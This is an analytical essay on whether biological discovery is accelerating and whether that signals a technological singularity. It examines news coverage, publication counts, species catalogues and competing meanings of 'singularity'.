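# Is biological discovery accelerating, and is that evidence of a technological singularity?

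## The claim and what "singularity" means

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for human affairs to continue as before. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and most writing about it concerns computers and artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who follow biology think the pace of discovery in that field is also a sign that a singularity is coming. They say new antibiotics, genome maps and gene therapies arrive so often that results which would once have made front pages now go almost unnoticed.

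Many scholars have looked at the same decades and believed nearly the opposite. The economics writer Noah Smith recalls in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026) that only a few years ago, many very smart people thought science was in terminal decline, with ever more researchers working to maintain a fraction of the old pace.

### The argument in steps

The argument from unnoticed discoveries to a singularity runs as follows.

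1. Biological discoveries that would once have led the news now pass unremarked.
2. So biologists are making more discoveries than they used to.
3. So the discovery rate is accelerating. The discovery rate is the number of discoveries that researchers make per year, under a stated rule for what counts as one, and acceleration is a rise in that rate over time.
4. So a technological singularity is nearer, or likelier, than it would otherwise seem.

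Step 2 compares two dates, while step 3 turns the comparison into a continuing trend. Any of the three inferences can fail while the others hold. Editors may have raised their standards, discoveries may slow after a productive decade, and the discovery rate can rise for centuries without a singularity.

The fullest statement of the first three steps is Pots and Pans by CCG's *The Future is Almost Here*, a blog post about the scientific announcements of January and February 2015. The blogger lists nine, including an antibiotic called teixobactin, a map of the human epigenome (the switches that turn genes on and off) and a new electron microscope, and complains that most such breakthroughs "barely get any press". The blogger thinks most of the nine would have been major news twenty or thirty years earlier. The evidence for this is thin, since it compares childhood memories of reading Life magazine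 with two months of headlines. The list is also generous, since it includes a cosmological model with no big bang and a suspicion that two more planets lie beyond Pluto. Teixobactin is on the list because it was the first new antibiotic in thirty years, which is better evidence that new antibiotics are rare than that discoveries are abundant.

That blogger never mentions a singularity. *Biology Singularity*, a blog post from September 2008, uses the word only in its title and doesn't discuss news coverage. It says that important discoveries in fundamental biology "are occurring almost daily", but much of its supporting list concerns things still to come, such as RNA drugs that doctors may soon inject and research groups "closing in on" the genetics of cancer. In BioSpace's *Are We Reaching the Biotech Singularity?*, from around 2017, the biotechnology writer Karl Thiel points to new kinds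 of treatment reaching patients, and admits in the first line that the title is hyperbole.

None of the three explains why a flood of discoveries should point to a singularity. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) offers a link. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that as a singularity approached, automation would take over higher- and higher-level jobs. Ideas would spread ever faster, and "even the most radical will quickly become commonplace". Vinge calls this a symptom, meaning that an approaching singularity would make radical ideas commonplace. The argument in steps depends on the converse, that commonplace radical ideas make an approaching singularity likely. This holds only to the extent that the ideas would have stayed remarkable with no singularity ahead. Yet Vinge writes that without superhuman intelligence, people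 would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Public indifference to a new antibiotic fits that description at least as well as it fits an approaching singularity.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, turned Vinge's symptom into a description of how a singularity feels to people living through it. People quickly go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel: "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". Altman also expects technological progress to keep accelerating. But the passage about wonders describes how fast people adapt, and they would get used to wonders even if these arrived at a steady rate.

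By late November 2026, the argument had new examples. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, listed events from six days. A mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, with help from the company's AI model Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI had posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. A physicist had put forward a quantum theory of gravity after months of work with an AI model, and a historian had used the same model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. Bauschard writes that any one of these "would have led the news a few years ago", but they instead "competed for the same news cycle".

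These examples come from outside biology. The post that confirmed the biggest of them, the Riemann proof, quickly drew nearly 30,000 likes and millions of views, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Bauschard's conclusion rests on a loop in which AI produces new knowledge and some of that knowledge goes into building better AI, not on the news. VentureBeat leaves open whether the month marked the start of a singularity or "the industrialization of theoretical research", in which people still choose the problems and supply the first ideas.

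In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) offers another explanation for the shrugs, which is that people keep changing the standard for what should alarm them. He recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Once that had happened, people insisted that nobody had ever doubted it and named some new feat as the real test. Aaronson does think that events are accelerating, but people can change the standard after one great result as easily as after a hundred, so the shrugs don't show how many there have been.

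The feeling of being swamped also long predates these writers. In *Bioinformaticians have been writing the same abstract for decades*, Luis Pedro Coelho (2026) traces it back to 1967, when Margaret Dayhoff, compiler of an early atlas of protein sequences, wrote that the number of known sequences was "growing explosively". The atlas grew from 100 pages in 1965 to 400 by 1969. Dayhoff was right about the sequences, but biologists have now been reporting an explosion for nearly sixty years, so such reports alone cannot show that the present is special.

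### Meanings of "singularity"

Writers use the word in step 4 for several different things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The oldest sense comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded it in the 1950s. They had discussed how ever-accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam did not mention machines smarter than people, and Vinge, who quotes him, thinks von Neumann had normal progress in mind.

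The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge's singularity is essentially the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which the old ways of understanding the world no longer work. He named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological science that improves the human intellect. Biology could therefore lead to a singularity in this sense, but most biological advances, such as a new antibiotic, don't increase intelligence. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

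The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that technology speeds itself up along a smooth curve. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeats these dates in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

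| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
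| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and the process races to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky points out that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the event-horizon school, which holds that nobody can make such predictions, and the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to leave the old curve once machines do the thinking. Yudkowsky calls a mixture of the three "Singularity paste".

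Altman's essay is a typical example. In it, he writes that humanity is "past the event horizon", that the "takeoff" has started, that AI tools helping to build better AI are a "larval version" of self-improvement, and that the whole process is "one smooth curve". In July 2026 he went further, saying in an interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, arguing that AI systems were not yet setting their own goals or sustaining themselves. The two could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the singularity, because Altman's gradual version requires neither of Jackson's conditions.

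Among AI researchers, the intelligence explosion is now the dominant meaning of "singularity". Smith, introducing Ramez Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), describes a widespread belief in the field that AI will get better at improving itself until its abilities "take off" and create a singularity. Accelerating discovery in biology bears most directly on the accelerating-change view. It bears on an intelligence explosion only if the discoveries, or whatever is speeding them up, also help to make smarter discoverers.

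### Rates and growth curves

Acceleration is a weaker claim than it sounds. The table shows four hypothetical ways a discovery rate could change over time, each starting from 100 discoveries a year.

| Curve | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steady increase | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 190 |
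| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 | 195 | 214 | 236 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 111 | 125 | 143 | 167 | 200 | 250 | 333 | 500 | 1,000 |

On the constant curve, knowledge accumulates at 100 discoveries a year, without accelerating. The other three curves accelerate, but they differ in their growth rate, the percentage by which a quantity rises each year. Under the steady increase, the discovery rate rises by ten every year. Because ten is a smaller share of the rate each year, the growth rate falls from 10 per cent to below 6. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, here 10 per cent, so every doubling takes the same time, a little over seven years. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises, from 11 per cent in the first year of the table to 100 per cent in the last. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and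 the curve reaches infinity in year 10. No real quantity can become infinite, so any real hyperbolic trend must end before then.

Of the four, only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Vinge writes loosely of "an exponential runaway", but he describes machines that build better machines "on a still-shorter time scale", so each doubling takes less time than the last, as on a hyperbola. Altman's smooth exponential has no special date. It always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, as Altman says, and it would have looked the same from any earlier point.

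The same property undermines a popular piece of evidence, the claim that humanity has learned more in the past few years than in all its previous history. The blogger at Pots and Pans by CCG recalls an article that said this. If a total doubles on a fixed schedule, each doubling adds as much as everything that came before it. If knowledge doubled every ten years, both the decade to 1950 and the decade to 2020 would have matched all earlier history.

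In year 3 the three accelerating curves are at 130, 133 and 143. A 10 per cent error in the counts would be enough to make them hard to tell apart, and few counts of discoveries are that accurate.

### What counts as a discovery

For the purpose of counting, a discovery is a new piece of knowledge about the living world. People who cite the number of discoveries as evidence often count other things too. Nintil, a blog about scientific progress, lists CRISPR, cancer immunotherapy, the mapping of the human genome and single-cell sequencing among biology's recent achievements. It calls them all "useful discoveries", though none on a level with Darwin's. But CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and single-cell sequencing are tools, immunotherapy is a treatment, and the genome map is a dataset. Tools, treatments, datasets and discoveries can each increase in number without the others increasing.

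Papers are the easiest to count but the furthest removed from discovery itself. Researchers have always been able to publish without finding much, and Ran Blekhman argues in *What is biology research for?* (2026) that generative AI now lets people write papers without doing any science.

Datasets provide the best real example of step 1. After the first genomes came those of chickens, mice, truffles and malaria parasites, faster and cheaper each time, until sequencing one was "no longer news", as National Geographic's *Yet-Another-Genome Syndrome* puts it. In this case, press coverage faded while sequencing really did accelerate. But the acceleration was in the output of data, and biologists may or may not learn something new from a sequenced genome. New tools are also only indirectly linked to discoveries, since a new microscope can lead to a thousand of them or very few.

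Treatments lag behind the knowledge they depend on. According to BioSpace, scientists discovered monoclonal antibodies, which bind to a single chosen target, in 1975. The first such drug won approval in 1986, and the class became a main driver of the industry only in the mid-1990s. A burst of new treatments may therefore reflect discoveries from a decade or two earlier. Faster discovery may also fail to produce such a burst. Markov Bio argues in an essay on biomedical progress that basic biological research has accelerated while medicine has not kept pace.

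### Questions for a judge of the argument

Anyone who wants to test the argument has to settle these questions, roughly in this order.

1. Do biological discoveries that would once have led the news really pass unremarked today? If they do, is the cause a larger number of discoveries, or has something else raised the news threshold, the importance a discovery needs in order to be reported prominently at a given time?
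2. Under one rule for what counts as a discovery, the same for every year, has the discovery rate in biology risen?
3. Are recent discoveries as important as older ones, or have lesser findings swollen the count?
4. Does any rise come from more research effort, or from higher research productivity, meaning more progress per unit of effort?
5. How much of the change is due to AI, which could close the kind of loop that Good described?
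6. Is the growth rate falling, constant or rising?
7. Which sense of "singularity" do the answers bear on, and would the record look much the same if no singularity were coming?

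## Using news coverage as a gauge of discovery

A front page has room for only a few stories. Whether a discovery appears there depends on its importance, the other news competing for space, and how much room editors give to science. People who see a sign of acceleration when discoveries go unnoticed assume that competition for space has grown, and that it has grown because biologists are discovering more.

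### A model of the news threshold

A simple model helps test that assumption. Suppose biologists make N discoveries a year, each with an importance of at least 1, and N/x of them have an importance of x or more. If N is 1,000, then 100 discoveries score 10 or more, ten score 100 or more, and one scores 1,000 or more. Editors have K prominent slots a year for biology and fill them with the K most important discoveries. The news threshold is the importance that exactly K discoveries meet or exceed, which is N/K.

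With 1,000 discoveries and ten front-page slots, the threshold for reaching the front page is an importance of 100. If the number of discoveries grows tenfold, the threshold rises to 1,000. A discovery of importance 300, which would have ranked about third in its year, now ranks about thirty-third and misses the front page. The threshold also rises to 1,000 if biologists make the same 1,000 discoveries and editors cut the ten slots to one. The discovery of importance 300 then misses the front page even though it still ranks about third.

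| Case | Discoveries a year | Slots | News threshold | Discoveries of importance 100 or more | Of these, unremarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Ten times the discoveries | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 90 |
| A tenth of the slots | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 9 |
| Twice the discoveries, a fifth of the slots | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 18 |

A full count of unremarked discoveries could distinguish the cases, which differ in the last column, but a handful of examples can't. Pots and Pans by CCG collected nine announcements from two months of 2015, a rate of 54 a year, but the blogger has no matching count for 1985 or 1995.

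The exact formula matters little. If great discoveries are rarer than the model assumes, so that the number above x is N/x², the threshold rises from 10 to about 32 instead of from 100 to 1,000. But it still depends only on the ratio of discoveries to slots, so a tenfold increase in discoveries raises it by the same amount as a tenfold cut in slots.

The observation also doesn't show when the discovery rate rose. Suppose the rate jumped from 1,000 to 10,000 in the year 2000 and has stayed flat ever since. A quarter of a century later, a reader who remembers the 1990s would still see 90 discoveries a year go unremarked that would have made the front page back then. If the rate had since fallen by half, to 5,000, the threshold would be 500 and the reader would still see 40 of them a year. The observation is therefore compatible with acceleration, a single past jump or even a decline.

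### The genome story

The model takes a discovery's importance as fixed, but genome sequencing shows that it can depend on what came before.

In July 1995, *Whole-genome random sequencing and assembly of Haemophilus influenzae Rd* (Fleischmann, Adams and colleagues) reported all 1,830,137 base pairs, or letters of DNA, of a bacterium that causes ear infections and meningitis. It was the first complete genome of any free-living organism. The team sequenced unselected pieces of the whole chromosome and then assembled them, without having to map the genome first. According to Discover's *Bacterium Tells All, Human Tells a Lot*, the team's leader, Craig Venter, had left the US National Institutes of Health because it would not fund the method, which its reviewers thought too radical to succeed. When a second bacterial genome followed within months, The Scientist, a magazine for biologists, ran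 the headline *First Completed Microbial Genomes Signal Birth Of New Area Of Study*. Venter already expected the work to become routine, and predicted that his institute could sequence ten or more microbes a year, according to a 1995 report in the archive of the Human Genome Project.

Looking back at the paper for National Geographic in 2010, the science writer Carl Zimmer recalled that in 1995 a scientist might spend a decade sequencing a single gene. The paper contained few big surprises about the bacterium, which had the genes for metabolism and for attaching to host cells that biologists expected. People were amazed that anyone could read so much DNA so quickly. In 1997, newspapers celebrated the first genome of *E. coli*, which had taken 17 co-authors years of work. By 2010, the inventor Jonathan Rothberg was showing an *E. coli* genome on a slide at Yale only to demonstrate that his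 new desktop machine could produce one in hours.

Zimmer was by then sick of headlines about new genomes and called the condition "yet-another-genome syndrome". He was complaining that editors still ran these stories. That same week, dozens of articles described the genome of the zebra finch. Apart from the unsurprising finding that about 800 genes were involved in learning to sing, they mostly contained promises of future experiments. So press interest faded later and less evenly than the declining novelty of the work justified.

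Eventually genomes stopped being news even within science. In *Science moves fast*, a forum thread from 2010 or later, a poster describes a paper whose researchers had sequenced the complete genomes of five strains of bacteria and reported them all in the supplementary information, the appendix for material that doesn't fit in the main paper.

Sequencing any one of those five strains would have made headlines in early 1995, because nobody had sequenced a bacterium before. The 1995 paper reported both a sequence and proof that such sequencing was possible, while later genomes could supply only a sequence. The five strains were therefore less important by the time of the forum post than they would have been in early 1995, regardless of any change in the threshold for coverage.

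Whether the hundredth genome counts as a discovery depends on the counting rule. A lenient rule would include it because it adds new facts about the living world, and the discovery rate would then soar along with the output of sequencing machines. A rule that requires a change in what biologists believe would exclude most genomes, but it would include a result that Zimmer does find newsworthy. By comparing hundreds of microbial genomes, biologists learned that lines of descent partly form a web, not simply a branching tree. The hundredth genome contributed to that result along with the others, and the rule would count them all together as one discovery.

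### How much science newspapers carry

The number of slots for science news has also changed a great deal. In *Public Attention to Science 1820–2010* (2012), the social psychologist Martin Bauer combined several earlier counts of science in books, periodicals and newspapers into one index covering two centuries. Science news rose above its long-term trend in four waves: 1842–1878, 1908–1928, 1950–1966, and from 1982 onwards. Coverage peaked in 1962 and hit a low in 1972. By the 2000s it was further above the trend than at any time since 1820. The 1972 low is not evidence that scientists had almost stopped making discoveries.

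Bauer tested six explanations for the waves, including economic growth, new media technology and crises in the public standing of science. Only one involves the amount of new knowledge, which Bauer measured by counting doctoral dissertations. These were above trend in 1880–1900 and again in the 1930s, while press attention was low in both periods and rose a decade or two later. If that pattern is real, news coverage reflects research only after a long delay. Bauer thinks the pattern deserves more study but calls the evidence on all six explanations inconclusive. Bauer sees much merit in the idea that each wave came with a new kind of communicator, from the scientist-politicians of Victorian Britain to the public-relations staff that laboratories employ now.

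Biology's share of science news has also changed. Physics and engineering dominated science coverage in the British press until the 1970s, and biomedical stories have gained ground since. By 1998, when Bauer published *The medicalisation of science news*, they had become the core of how the media presented science to the public.

This is the news record's best support for the acceleration argument. If biology had more room in the papers and important discoveries still went unmentioned, then discoveries must have multiplied faster than the room for them. But Bauer's index measures the amount of coverage, not its prominence. For the years after 1990, it relies on keyword searches for nuclear power, the environment, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology, topics that were likely to boom. It also stops in 2006, by which time American newspapers had been closing their science sections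 for more than a decade.

Those sections multiplied in the 1980s. The number of US papers with a weekly section containing at least a page and a half of science or health news rose from 19 to 66 in two years, according to a survey reported in The Scientist's *Is More News Better?*. Russell's *Covering Controversial Science* (2006) reports that the number peaked at 95 in 1989, then fell to 44 by 1992 and 34 by 2005. By 2012 it was back to 19, according to CJR's *Hard Numbers* (2013).

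Cristine Russell, a former science reporter for The Washington Post, attributes this to a lack of money. Computer advertisements had helped to pay for the sections in the 1980s, but the sections never built a strong advertising base, and newspapers were cutting back everywhere. Many surviving sections turned to health and fitness, and the share that called themselves science sections fell from 30 per cent in 1992 to 12 per cent by the time of Russell's count. Broadcasters made similar cuts. CNN closed its science, space and technology unit, and cable news gave science and technology one minute in every 300, according to The Nation's *Unpopular Science*.

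The number of sections fell by a factor of five, from 95 to 19. If the prominent slots for biology had shrunk in proportion, the threshold in the model would have risen from 100 to 500 with no change in biology. The actual loss of space was uneven. The New York Times kept and enlarged its Tuesday section, Science Times. Fiona Clark and Deborah Illman analysed 985 of the section's articles, taking one random issue a month from five years between 1980 and 2000. They found that its science content had more than tripled, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

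The web also gave science news more space, though mostly in less prominent places. Danish national newspapers ran 211 science articles in one week of November 1999 and 482 in the matching week of 2012. Online publication accounted for the entire rise. Science's share of all news stayed at about 3.7 per cent because the total amount of news grew at about the same rate.

Science coverage in Italian newspapers rose and fell much as it did in British ones. Massimiano Bucchi and Renato Mazzolini, who studied the years 1946 to 1997, found a peak in the late 1960s, a decline, and a recovery from the 1980s. More recently, a group at the University of Padua has tracked the share of articles with substantial scientific or technological content in eight Italian newspapers. Il Bo Live's *The effects of the coronavirus on Italian newspapers* reports that this share fell from 5.32 per cent in 2017 to 4.50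 per cent in 2019, then jumped to 5.84 per cent in 2020. The jump was due to the pandemic, which also pushed cancer research out of the leading topics. Even a very good result in oncology would have had much more difficulty getting into the news that year.

### Shorter attention and louder claims

A discovery can also lead the news and still seem to have gone unnoticed if people forget it by the next day. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues measured how long topics hold the public's interest in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019). They took the 50 most used hashtags of every hour from a collection of 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics rose and fell more steeply, but their peaks were no higher. The team found similar changes in film ticket sales, Google searches, Reddit discussions and,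 over a century, the phrases in books.

They explain this with a model from ecology, in which topics compete for attention as species compete for food. A topic grows as people imitate one another, then people get bored and newer topics take over. The team could reproduce the changes by adjusting only the speed at which people produce and consume content, so the changes don't require a more eventful world. In the simplest version, with one topic on its own, doubling that speed halves how long the topic lasts without changing the height of its peak.

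The list always had 50 places, so shorter stays meant that more hashtags reached it. About 25,000 different hashtags made the top 50 in 2013 and about 37,000 in 2016. If science news behaves the same way, more discoveries may get brief prominence than before, and fewer may stay prominent for long. Someone who grew up with weekly magazines could easily experience that as neglect. Scientists' own attention seems to have changed much less. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found hardly any acceleration in citations of physics papers or visits to Wikipedia pages.

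Meanwhile, researchers have been describing their work in stronger terms, which makes it harder for an editor to pick out the important results. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) searched PubMed titles and abstracts for 25 positive, 25 negative and 25 neutral words. The positive words, reprinted in Language Log's *Positivity?*, include "amazing", "assuring" and "astonishing". Such words appeared in 2.0 per cent of abstracts in 1974–80 and 17.5 per cent in 2014. "Robust", "novel", "innovative" and "unprecedented" rose most steeply.

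Vinkers and colleagues doubt that the growing use of positive words in abstracts reflects reality. Christiaan Vinkers told the website Retraction Watch, in a remark that The Scientist repeats, that if everything is robust and novel, "then there is no distinction". Biologists may have been finding more that was novel, and some of the words have ordinary technical uses, since a dye can be bright and a statistical method robust. But a rise of almost ninefold in the share of abstracts would be an extraordinary improvement in the average paper. Vinkers and colleagues report that negative words rose too, from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent, while neutral words showed no clear increase and neither did positive words in published books.

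Talk of a singularity can itself be part of this inflation. When the website Edge.org asked almost 200 thinkers to name the most interesting recent scientific news, many chose advances that they expected to transform humanity, such as CRISPR. *What's the Biggest Science News?*, an irritated column in Scientific American, responds that pundits have greeted "each new genuine or spurious advance" in genetics, neuroscience and AI with such predictions, and that people still love, grieve, age and die much as they did in 1929, when the chemist J. D. Bernal predicted that science would soon redesign them. Readers who have heard so many of these promises may well dismiss the next one, even if it is sound.

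### Breakthroughs that come faster and shrink

The discoveries considered so far have been as important as the old ones, or have lost importance only through repetition. New discoveries may also be getting smaller. In an online discussion about charting breakthroughs in AI research, one commenter gave an example in which discoveries arrive faster and faster while progress slows down. The first discovery arrives at time 1 and adds one unit of knowledge. The waits for the next ones are a half, a third, a quarter and so on, but each discovery adds only half as much knowledge as the one before.

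| Discovery | Time | Wait | Knowledge added | Knowledge per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 1.50 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3rd | 1.83 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4th | 2.08 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 5th | 2.28 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 6th | 2.45 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 0.19 |

Suppose that a discovery counts as a breakthrough if it is worth at least 1/16 of a unit. An observer at time 2.4 has seen five breakthroughs at ever shorter intervals and would reasonably expect a sixth very soon. The sixth discovery arrives at 2.45, but it and every later one fall below the threshold, so the breakthroughs stop without first slowing down. The observer may then lower the threshold to 1/32 of a unit, and the breakthroughs on the chart will continue to accelerate.

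Someone objected that a discovery an eighth or a sixteenth the size of the first hardly counts as a breakthrough. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that a slower decline in size would be much harder to notice. If each discovery adds 99 per cent as much as the last, progress speeds up until about the hundredth discovery and then slows. But the next 176 discoveries are still at least 1/16 the size of the first, and each arrives sooner than the one before, so a count of breakthroughs would not show that progress had begun to slow.

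The example doesn't show that biological discoveries have become less important, but it does offer another possible explanation for the muted response to them. News reports describe discoveries by type, such as a new antibiotic or a new gene for a disease, and later discoveries of the same type can matter less than earlier ones. A reader who remembers when a new disease gene made the front page will think that editors have stopped paying attention, but the editors may have correctly judged that the latest one matters less.

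### A better news test

A fair test would start from a list of events compiled without reference to the news. The list should cover a few kinds of event that have occurred for decades and that someone records independently of the press, such as the first identification of a virus that infects people or of the gene behind an inherited disease. Choosing the kinds in advance avoids relying on memory to select events, since people judge recent events differently from old ones. The list should also give each event's place in its series, so that the test does not treat the first disease gene as equal to the thousandth.

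A count of news coverage should use the same outlets throughout, and someone has to look at the actual pages. Bauer's team did this for the British press from 1946 onwards, reading several papers on ten random days in every second year. Counting by electronic labels is quicker but can give badly wrong results. *Below the Fold*, a dashboard of every New York Times article since 2000, shows about 900 pieces a year in the "Science" section until 2003, then 159 in 2005, then at least 839 in 2006. The count fell because the paper was setting up a separate health section and for a while filed much of the science desk's work under "Health" or "Opinion". Many articles from 2006 to 2009 also appear in the archive two or three times, and the dashboard's maker had to remove about 62,000 duplicates.

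The last step is to correct for changes in the front-page space given to biology. Suppose, with invented figures, that the list has 20 events for 1985–1995, of which eight made the front page, and 40 for 2015–2025, of which four did. An event's chance of making the front page has fallen from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, a factor of four. If the same papers now run half as many front-page stories on biology, the lost space accounts for a factor of two, and the doubling of events accounts for the other factor of two, provided that the later events are as important as the earlier ones.

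In that example, however, the evidence that discoveries doubled comes from the list, which has 20 events in one decade and 40 in the other. The newspapers show only how editors responded. Anyone with such a list can measure the discovery rate without news coverage, and coverage alone reveals little about it.

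## Counting papers, findings and data

Librarians, taxonomists and database curators have counted biology's output for decades. Catalogues of species and disease genes record discoveries more directly than indexes of papers do. Databases of sequences and structures have grown fastest.

### Papers

In the mid-twentieth century, Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer of the statistical study of science, argued that the scientific literature grows exponentially, meaning that the number of papers added each year rises in proportion to the number already published. He also expected this growth to level off, forming an S-shaped curve, because people and money are limited.

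Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested both ideas on records that go back to the seventeenth century. They combined four databases and fitted curves to the running total of publications up to 2018. For the life sciences, a single exponential curve fitted better than a single S-shaped curve and gave growth of 5.07 per cent a year, which doubles the total every 14.0 years. The fit improved a great deal when they split the record into periods with different growth rates, choosing the dates that best suited the data. In the last period, which began around 1945, the life sciences grew by 4.79 per cent a year and doubled every 14.8 years.

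A field with a million papers that grows at a steady 5 per cent a year adds 50,000 papers in the first year and about 99,000 in the fifteenth. Its yearly output accelerates, but its growth rate stays constant, so the growth is exponential, not hyperbolic.

On a hyperbolic curve, the latest growth rate would be the highest. Bornmann and colleagues found that the literature of science as a whole grew fastest from 1815 to 1881, at 5.62 per cent a year. It grew by 2.87 per cent a year before that period, 3.78 per cent from then until 1952, and 5.08 per cent since.

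Their fits look more precise than they are. A running total can only rise, and once it is large a bad year hardly changes it, so a smooth curve will fit it well even if the yearly output is erratic. The "life sciences" category is also much wider than biology, as it includes nursing, dentistry and surgery. Researchers can also turn one piece of work into several papers, but Bornmann and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the growth comes mostly from an increase in the number of scientists, since individual scientists publish no more than they used to after an adjustment for co-authors.

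Yearly figures are available for MEDLINE, an index of biomedical journals. The table's figures up to 2000 come from the National Library of Medicine (2003), and the later ones come from its *Citations Added to MEDLINE® by Fiscal Year*. The growth rates are calculated from those figures.

| Fiscal year | Records added | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 151,635 | |
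| 1980 | 266,730 | 3.8% |
| 2000 | 442,000 | 2.6% |
| 2020 | 952,919 | 3.9% |
| 2022 | 1,369,611 | 19.9% |
| 2023 | 1,279,327 | −6.6% |

For 55 years, growth stayed between about 2.5 and 4 per cent. Eisenhaber (2022) describes most of the same period in absolute terms. Each year's additions exceeded the previous year's by about 8,000 up to 2000, and by about 23,000 from then until 2017. In percentage terms this change of pace is modest, because the yearly output had also grown.

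The jump after 2020 is harder to interpret because researchers wrote a great deal about COVID-19 while the library was switching from human to automatic indexing. The figures count papers by when the library indexed them, so faster indexing raises the count even if nobody writes more. Chatbots did not cause the jump, since the 2022 fiscal year ended on 30 September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

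Since then, researchers have started using AI to write papers. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves". They estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. Polishing an abstract with a model doesn't increase the number of papers, but other uses do. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues counted papers that take one risk factor and one disease from a free American health survey and report an association between them. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. The survey offers thousands of such pairings, and a model can write up each one in an afternoon.

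PubMed, the larger database that contains MEDLINE, has not yet shown a matching surge. The National Library of Medicine issued PubMed's 2026 edition in 1,334 files, or about 40 million records at the usual 30,000 per file. The 2025 edition had 1,274 files, so the total grew by a little under 5 per cent. If that percentage rises, it will be poor evidence of faster discovery, because papers becoming easier to write would produce the same rise.

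### Species, disease genes and protein functions

A species enters the catalogue when a taxonomist publishes a formal description of it. In a 2025 study, Li, Yang and Wang, working with John Wiens of the University of Arizona and others, traced these descriptions for about two million living species. They found that the highest yearly numbers all fall between 2000 and 2020, not around 1900 as earlier researchers had thought. Taxonomists described more than 16,000 species a year between 2015 and 2020, according to the University of Arizona's *New species are now being discovered faster than ever before, study suggests*. The record year was 2020, with 17,044. The yearly number passed its early-twentieth-century high only after 2008, according to Oliveau's *Scientists are discovering new species faster than ever, study finds*.

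The catalogue of known species gives the best support for acceleration of any of these catalogues, but the acceleration is mild. Wiens points out that people discovered 15 per cent of all known species in the past 20 years. If the rate had been constant since 1758, when Linnaeus published the starting point of modern animal names, the share would be 7.6 per cent, so the recent rate is about twice the historical average. The catalogue is growing by roughly 0.8 per cent a year and would take about 85 years to double at that pace, while the stock of life-science papers doubles in under 15 years.

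The total also combines groups with opposite trends. Descriptions of fungi and bacteria have risen steeply, helped by genetic tools that can separate species that look identical. The rate for insects as a whole has not increased recently, and the rates for birds and mammals peaked in the 1700s. At deep-sea hydrothermal vents, biologists describe about 12 species a year, and that rate is not increasing. *Taxonomic efforts in deep sea hydrothermal vents are approaching total coverage* (2026) concludes that biologists are running out of new species to describe there.

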